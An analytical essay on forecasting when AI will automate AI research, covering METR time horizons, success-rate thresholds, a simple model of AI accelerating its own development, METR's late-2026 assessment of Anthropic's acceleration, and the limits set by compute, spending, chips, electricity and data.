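The threshold is the hardest of the four choices, because nobody knows what horizon a person has. METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who completed it, so by that measure skilled people succeed at tasks of every length. Counting their failures would give them a finite horizon, but that horizon would depend on who they were and when they gave up. A commenter in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks what a 50% chance of success at year-long tasks would mean for someone a company had hired. It could mean that half the tasks take the person longer than a year, or that the person could not do half of them in ten years.

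Organisations complete long projects by dividing them into short ones. A system with a horizon of one month might finish a year-long project if it could plan the parts and check the results. It might also fail because small errors accumulated across the parts, and the horizon alone doesn't show which would happen.

Horizons can also differ by orders of magnitude between fields, according to Epoch AI. It gives this as one reason people still write so many of their own emails, which usually take much less than an hour, even if AI can do most hour-long tasks. A threshold chosen for software engineers therefore doesn't carry over to office work, let alone to everything covered by HLMI.

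Forecasters have chosen very different thresholds. In the original AI 2027 forecast, Lifland required an 80% horizon of ten years for superhuman coding, while a co-author required a month and a half. The first threshold is 80 times the second, or 6.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, going from the lower threshold to the higher one takes more than two years.

Judgments also shift with the latest model. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months on a plain exponential with his doubling time of four months. He and Lifland had also shortened their doubling times from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. With these and some smaller changes, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early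 2032 to mid-2030.

By August the group considered the threshold a huge weakness of the method. Lifland and colleagues write that it's unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three approaches gave similar dates, which is mildly encouraging, although the same few people chose the inputs for each.

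### Half the time or four times in five

The required success rate can matter as much as the length of the task. Before METR's March correction, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 times its 80% horizon. That is a gap of 3.8 doublings, so at the 131-day rate, requiring 80% success would delay every threshold by nearly 500 days. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours, so the delay is at least two doublings, or 260 days. Its 80% horizon would take about 700 days to grow from four hours to a working month, compared with 440 days for its 50% horizon to grow from 16 hours.

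The right success rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. A system that succeeds half the time may be very useful to a programmer who can test its work and discard failures in a minute, but even 80% is too low when a mistake could ruin an expensive training run. Forecasts of when AI will replace people, rather than help them, should generally use the higher rate.

This calculation also assumes that both horizons grow at the same pace. They have grown at roughly the same pace on METR's tasks, but data from real work cast doubt on the assumption.

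### What happens inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with data on how AI companies use their own models. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR's horizons gives much longer estimates, about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times). He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 implied.

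Naam raised his OpenAI figure above what the company's data give directly, to allow for tasks that researchers had described ambiguously, impossible tasks, and faults in the agents' tools. He read the Google figure from a chart that the company published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the horizon is growing.

OpenAI's numbers support the rough size of his estimate. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, unassisted success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's type of curve through them gives the following horizons.

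| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 150 days |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 570 days |

The 80% row is unreliable because it extends the curve well below two hours from only two points. If the pattern is real, though, it explains much of the dispute, because agents at OpenAI have improved at nearly the benchmark's pace on tasks they complete half the time, while their reliability on short tasks has hardly changed. If these rates continued from October 2026, the 50% horizon would reach one working month in 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it around 2041. Seven months of data cannot support either date, but the comparison shows how much the forecast depends on the success rate chosen.

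Some of the gap between benchmark and workplace arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, and says that METR and the AI 2027 team both expected a gap. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap falls from a factor of 33 to about 3 at OpenAI, and from 41 to about 4 at Google.

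The tasks also differ. Nathan Witkin writes in Transformer that METR acknowledges several features of its tasks: a computer can score them, they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI give agents whatever work they need done. Those agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

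OpenAI's series also lacks a fixed set of tasks, and the company warns that the tasks researchers delegate may have changed as models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. For the earlier figures in its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Those figures also include tasks completed with human help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. They therefore do not form a single trend with the unassisted rates from November.

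People who rely on the benchmark trend reply that models could perform worse on real work and still improve at the same rate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, points to METR's original paper, which rated how "messy" each task was. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If the same holds for real work, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings and would delay the forecast dates by about 660 days at the 131-day rate. A threefold gap would delay them by about 210 days.

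Todd also concedes that none of the tasks in that comparison were as messy as original research. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's November update still shows exponential growth on some capabilities. The benchmark trend is therefore reasonable evidence about well-defined software work. For research as a whole, a forecaster should add the delay and allow for slower growth, at least until a company reports several models' results on one fixed set of real tasks.

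## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

A trend fitted to past data includes whatever help AI gave researchers in those years, but not any later growth in that help. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If better models make this work faster, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up again. I. J. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on this loop, but did not say how strong it would have to be.

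### The loop in two equations

The simplest model has two quantities. S is the level of software, meaning how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power. E is cumulative research effort, all the work that people and machines have done so far.

S = E^r

growth of E per year = k × S

The exponent r determines how much software improves as research effort accumulates. When r is 1, doubling the cumulative effort doubles the software level. When r is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the level, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second equation describes the case where AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a year on the same computers. The constant k only sets the unit of time.

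For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the change in time:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
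|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 29 months | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. AI improves itself in every row, but each doubling takes less time than the last only when r is above 1. In the previous section's faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which would correspond to an r of about 1.18 if software and time horizons doubled together.

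Estimating r requires a count of research effort, which is hard to define. Suppose cumulative effort grew eightfold over some period while software became twelve times as efficient. Then r is log 12 ÷ log 8, or about 1.2. Someone who counts effort differently might find that it grew twentyfold, which gives an r of 0.83 for the same improvement in software. The model can therefore predict an explosion under one reasonable count and a slowdown under another. The two counts might differ in whether a brilliant researcher counts the same as a new recruit, or in how they include the computing that experiments use.

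### Why the growth would not be infinite

With r at 1.2, the doubling times add up to only 9.2 times the first one. If the first takes six months, the software becomes infinitely good after 4.6 years, which is impossible. In the equations, AI can turn effort into better software instantly. By the fortieth doubling, software a trillion times better than today's would be doubling every two days, faster than anyone could train and test a large model. The equations also hold r constant, although ideas might become much harder to find, and include no limit on how efficiently a program can use a computer. The model can help show whether growth speeds up at first, but it isn't useful for predicting where the growth ends.

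Experiments could slow the loop much earlier. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup is at most fivefold.

The equations can include the same limit. If doubling S multiplies the speed of research by 2^b instead of 2, with b between 0 and 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − b) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 and b at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long, so the loop slows down. It speeds up only if r × b is above 1. An estimate of r above 1 therefore doesn't show that an explosion will happen, because a shortage of computing for experiments could still prevent it.

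The 20 days of waiting can shrink, though. Better software lets the same computers run more experiments, and companies keep buying more computers. Researchers with a large supply of AI labour can also choose questions that need little computing. Someone with good judgment needs fewer experiments to reach the same result.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gives the largest role to what it calls "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from their results. In the model, better coding lets a project run experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more useful.

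The model extends METR's time horizons to a length that the group guesses would correspond to an automated coder. It then adjusts the trend, because limits on chips, investment, recruitment or energy can slow progress by slowing the growth of inputs, while AI's help with research speeds it up. The group also expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, so it prefers a curve that goes to infinity, though users can choose a plain exponential.

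The next milestone after the automated coder is the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher. The time between the two depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when experiments still need computing power, how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

From then on, AI does all the research. The group defines the later milestones by gaps in ability between people. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. A superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some runs of the model, the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration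 dies down, and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

The fastest runs usually depend on what the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", in which taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In the simple model, r represents the same balance. Tom Davidson and Houlden had studied it mainly through trends in how efficiently software reaches a given performance. The AI Futures Project considers taste more useful to track because it expects taste to drive most of any explosion.

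Taste is also much harder to measure than coding, as METR's experiment with test designs showed. The group says that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR measured its horizons, but the group guessed the horizon that counts as an automated coder. It also largely guessed how much AI was already speeding up researchers, which it called "unfortunately unclear". The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. The group describes the model's translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so the dates for top-expert-dominating AI are less reliable than those for research milestones.

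Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore treated the model's output as one piece of evidence. Lifland put his median date for the automated coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. But he expected the later stages to go faster, and raised the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on those later stages than on the date of the automated coder, but knew of no single method he trusted more.

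### The critique of the 2025 model

This was the group's second attempt. The first was the set of calculations behind the AI 2027 scenario, which the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticised in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal showed that the model's faster-than-exponential curve gave nearly the same date however capable current systems were. The curve also fitted METR's older measurements poorly when run backwards. Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and corrected the model, but defended forecasting with such models.

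In December 2025 the group defended modelling on the grounds that an explicit model lets readers see which assumptions produce the date and substitute their own. This is fair, and titotal's critique is good evidence for it, since nobody could have found those faults in an intuition. But making the assumptions explicit does not make the date accurate. The new model moved the group's median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, and the group attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI.

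Much of that delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. Less than a year later, METR's findings at Anthropic contradicted that assumption.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

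Zvi quotes METR's summary of the material it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training computation, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, but its two leading specialists on measuring acceleration met METR frequently.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind this estimate was the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own index.

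Anthropic's system card for its model Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The newer models are unreleased, so outsiders can't test them or check the part of the curve that bends most.

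The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The difference matters to forecasters because an estimate of 1.4 implies five months of extra progress over the past year, while 1.9 implies eleven.

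### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research, because Anthropic might have hired more people, bought more computing power or had a good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

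The AI Futures Project turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, calculated roughly as 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, where 0.9 is the extra progress in METR's main estimate. Applying the same 80% to METR's other estimates gives very different results.

| Total acceleration | Source of the figure | Speed-up due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.32 |
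| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.52 |

The 80% is a guess too. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the main estimate would give 1.45.

Lifland and colleagues point out that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much larger than it sounds, because it requires a far greater increase in staff productivity. Suppose half of all progress comes from growth in computing, which AI doesn't affect. Software progress then has to run 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. If a fifth of the time in software research is spent waiting for experiments, the remaining four-fifths has to go about 3.7 times as fast.

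Anthropic's employees report even larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

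METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in which Anthropic looked for signs that its models could automate research. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small, its answer options coarse and its framing questionable. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Self-reports can evidently mislead in either direction, so a forecaster shouldn't adjust the 12 downward and treat the result as a measurement.

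In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, if a line of code is worth what it used to be. Others at METR disagree. A standard formula from economics shows how such an estimate can depend on the weight given to code. Suppose research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power. If code's power is one-half, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If the power is one-third, output doubles. AI may also write longer code than people do for the same job, which would lower both figures.

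In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Extrapolating from these figures is risky because the result depends heavily on the curve chosen. By February 2027, a straight line reaches about 51%, while an S-shaped curve, on which the odds keep multiplying by the same factor, reaches at least 92%. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

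Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It discloses that Anthropic redacted, in the public version, most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark analysis but not much of the data on algorithms, computing and experiments that would show whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research can continue.

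Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

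Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

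The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

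The redactions matter most for the question of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training computation or computing for experiments would stop further progress within twelve months. If that is right, the factor b in the equations above is not about to fall sharply. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so other researchers can't check it for the mistake METR worries it may have made.

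### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project had not expected a speed-up of this size. In August, less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. At the time, he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published new estimates using several methods. All the estimates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may not hold given recent pauses in development.

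| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, July 2027 if all meaningful automation happened in the past year |
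| Use a toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software can improve itself explosively without more computing |
| Filter the AI Futures Model for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their authors regard them as cautious in that respect. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The straight-line method relies on METR's finding of faster progress, and the methods based on staff reports and automation ratings rely on information from Anthropic. If the company's position in late 2026 is unusual, or its data are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong at once.

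The last method in the table runs the existing model many times with all its uncertain inputs and discards every run that doesn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The remaining runs give the earliest date because they usually start with AI that has better research taste, equal in the median case to that of a typical human researcher, and because they include the effect of further automation.

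If the runs must also have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates move later. The extra progress due to AI would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. That 3.5-fold growth is extremely fast, though slower than in most of the runs that pass the November filter alone. Another factor of 3.5 would bring the speed-up to about 3.5 in May 2027. This forecast is sensitive to small errors in the May 2026 estimate. If the true figure then was 1.4, the growth factor is only 1.75, and the speed-up in May 2027 would be 2.2.

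Filtering also treats the 1.7 speed-up as known, although METR's analyses are compatible with values from almost no speed-up to more than 2.5. If a forecaster starts with the model's 4% probability of a speed-up this large, and considers METR's findings ten times as likely if the speed-up is real than if it is not, the probability of the speed-up rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.96), or 29%. It reaches 50% only if the findings are 24 times as likely. Anyone who trusted the August model should have moved their forecast much earlier, but not as early as the filtered dates.

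The best reply is that nobody should have trusted the August model that much. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model and the low starting probability both become less credible. But so does the filtered forecast, because it comes from the same model. The group looked for the source of the error in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. Until it does, the February 2027 median depends on the few runs that happened to match one observation, possibly for the wrong reasons.

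The overall forecast, that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, is well supported if the estimated speed-up of 1.7 is roughly right and the pace holds. If the speed-up is 1.3, as METR's comparison across all developers would imply, 2027 looks early.

### How other forecasters responded

Zvi agreed with METR's findings but changed his dates very little, because he had already expected them and was surprised that others were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Zvi wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

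Lorica considers the central finding significant despite the wide range and the redactions, but questions how far it applies beyond tasks with clear answers. Naam's OpenAI figures, described in the previous section, provide some support for that doubt, because the company's agents became only slightly more reliable on short research tasks between March and October.

Both sets of data could be correct, because they cover different companies and use different measures. But the feedback loop depends on AI's research ability rather than its benchmark scores. If Anthropic has become better mainly at training models for tasks that a computer can check, its index will rise quickly, but each new model will add less to the next round of research than the index suggests. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement for this reason. It also says the estimate could understate future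 progress if AI takes over more of the research and progress speeds up again.

We also can't tell from a single reading of 1.7 whether r × b is above 1. When AI first does a substantial share of the research, progress speeds up even if returns are diminishing, because AI is adding to the work people already do. If people contribute 10 units of research a month and AI adds 7, the total is 1.7 times what it was, whatever the value of r. The difference appears only once AI does most of the work, when each improvement takes either less time than the last or more.

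## Checking what could slow or stop progress

AI progress can follow a projected curve only while its inputs keep growing. In November 2026 METR saw no convincing sign that Anthropic would run short of any of these inputs within twelve months, but many forecasts depend on growth well after that. A forecaster can test a curve by listing the inputs it needs, asking how long each can keep growing at its present rate, and recalculating the forecast date on the assumption that one of them stops growing.

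### If computing power grows more slowly

Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation used for training has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. If it grows g-fold a year, the next hundredfold increase takes log 100 ÷ log g years, which is 2.9 years at fivefold growth and 11.4 years at 1.5-fold growth. Growth would fall close to the slower rate if developers stopped increasing their budgets, because better hardware alone increases computation about 1.4-fold a year, according to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on LessWrong.

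Growth in capability would slow less than growth in computation if algorithms kept improving. The same post estimates that better algorithms triple the effectiveness of a given amount of computation each year. The table starts from a 50% time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 131 days, and assumes the horizon's growth follows effective compute.

| Case | Growth of effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to reach a working year |
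|---|---|---|---|
| Computation keeps growing fivefold a year | 15-fold a year | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Computation slows to 1.5-fold, algorithms keep their pace | 4.5-fold a year | 236 days | 4.5 years |
| Computation slows to 1.5-fold, algorithms slow in proportion | 2-fold a year | 520 days | 9.9 years |

The slowdown costs two years if algorithms keep their pace and more than seven if they don't. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the third case. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computation spent on experiments, then:

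growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

A grows at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of E therefore halves the growth rate of A. If the growth rate of training computation also halves, so does that of the time horizon.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share training methods, so differences in computation should explain most of the differences in time horizon. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line with a similar slope in both families, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider this decisive.

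Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that the 50% horizon will reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the simple trend suggested. Higher thresholds are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

Those delays now look too long for the nearer milestones. They were calculated with the old seven-month doubling time, but if the 50% horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The strict link between computation and capability is also doubtful, since METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Faster growth in computing for experiments could still have contributed.

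Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model also rules out AI researchers making up for a shortage of computing. The evidence on this differs between companies. According to Mother Jones magazine, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly, on a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic.

### How long each input can keep growing

**Spending.** If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in computation requires spending to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed three years later by one that costs about $46 billion.

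Companies are already borrowing heavily. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The largest cloud companies issued $279 billion of that, over two and a half times their total for 2025. Lenders have become more selective. In three months, the extra interest they demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and by 1.78 points for Oracle.

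The same article cites a report that OpenAI could spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts. If its costs and revenue both grew 3.6-fold a year, the shortfall would reach about $570 billion in 2028, more than the $500 billion figure for the whole AI sector's borrowing this year. So spending can keep its present pace for more than a few years only if revenue grows considerably faster than costs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paying customers. Much of the rest went on training and research, which a company can cut quickly if investors lose patience.

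Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will become cautious before they run out of money. Because the returns are uncertain, they will probably pay for one increase in scale, see what the products earn, and then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase also takes longer to build than the last, so investors will have to wait longer for results.

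**Chips and memory.** A shortage of chips has already interrupted one trend. Each main GPT model had used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that continuing the trend would have tied up about half of them for three months. The company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Chips also need fast memory to supply them with data, so a shortage of either limits how much computing power a company can install.

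Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years was unrealistic, because it would require ten times as much computing capacity each year. A three-year interval might be feasible, but it would still require capacity to grow almost fivefold each year.

AI progress continued despite the pause in pretraining. Companies found they could get more from their chips by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones on three of four measures, and no faster on the fourth. A forecaster who finds an input running out should look for a substitute before forecasting a later date.

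A substitute may also provide only a one-time gain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may owe its strong results to an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

**Electricity.** If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per unit of electricity each year, fivefold annual growth in computation would require 3.6 times as much power each year. A company that uses one gigawatt today would then need about 46 gigawatts in three years, nearly a tenth of average electricity consumption in the United States. Spreading the work over many sites makes it easier to find the power, but somebody still has to build the power stations and grid connections, which often takes longer than three years.

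**Data.** Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. When developers divide computation efficiently between larger models and more text, the text they need grows roughly as the square root of computation. Fivefold annual growth in computation therefore requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, a stock ten times the size of today's training sets would last 2.9 years.

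Developers can also train models on text written by other models, or on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Training on such problems helps less with skills that only a person can judge, so a shortage of text could make progress more uneven without stopping it.

Some aggressive forecasts already allow for limits like these. In AI 2027's calculations, computing and algorithms grow half as fast after 2028, although *Comments on AI 2027*, another LessWrong post, includes the criticism that even this is implausible. The halving applies to the logarithm, so computation grows 2.35-fold instead of about 5.5-fold.

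### Objections to the approach itself

Some critics think the forecast date would be wrong even if every input kept growing, because the returns are poor or the method has basic flaws.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the claim that rapid progress will continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. That increase would take 8.6 years if computation grew fivefold a year, and 34 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. He thinks the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will also become too expensive to sustain, and he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

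Ord's error figure measures how well a model predicts text, and a small fall in that error can accompany a large gain in what the model can do. The time horizon doubled about eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, a roughly 250-fold increase, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied computation only 125-fold. But Ord expected little slowing in 2026, so that year's fast progress does not refute his forecast.

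*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that even if investment only kept pace with the economy, better algorithms (threefold a year) and hardware (1.4-fold a year) would still increase effective compute 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. This reply works if algorithms improve regardless of how many experiments researchers can run. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about experiments, the gain from algorithms would shrink too. Even so, slower progress need not put AGI far off. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will start to transform the world.

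Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the parity claim. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that systems that generate text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of how the world works, sensory experience and the capacity to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it.

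The planning part of LeCun's argument has held up worst. A system that could not plan would struggle in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% there with the standard harness. These results hardly bear on the part about sensory experience, because they come from puzzles, mathematics and software. Developers now also add reinforcement learning and tools to their language models, so LeCun could be right about text prediction but wrong about the systems companies build from it. Even LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he thought it could take much longer.

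A stronger version of this objection is that present systems cannot invent the methods that would replace them. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks, some at least ten times better than published ones. The model worked without human help between rounds, but an automatic evaluator scored every attempt, and no such evaluator exists for a new theory of learning.

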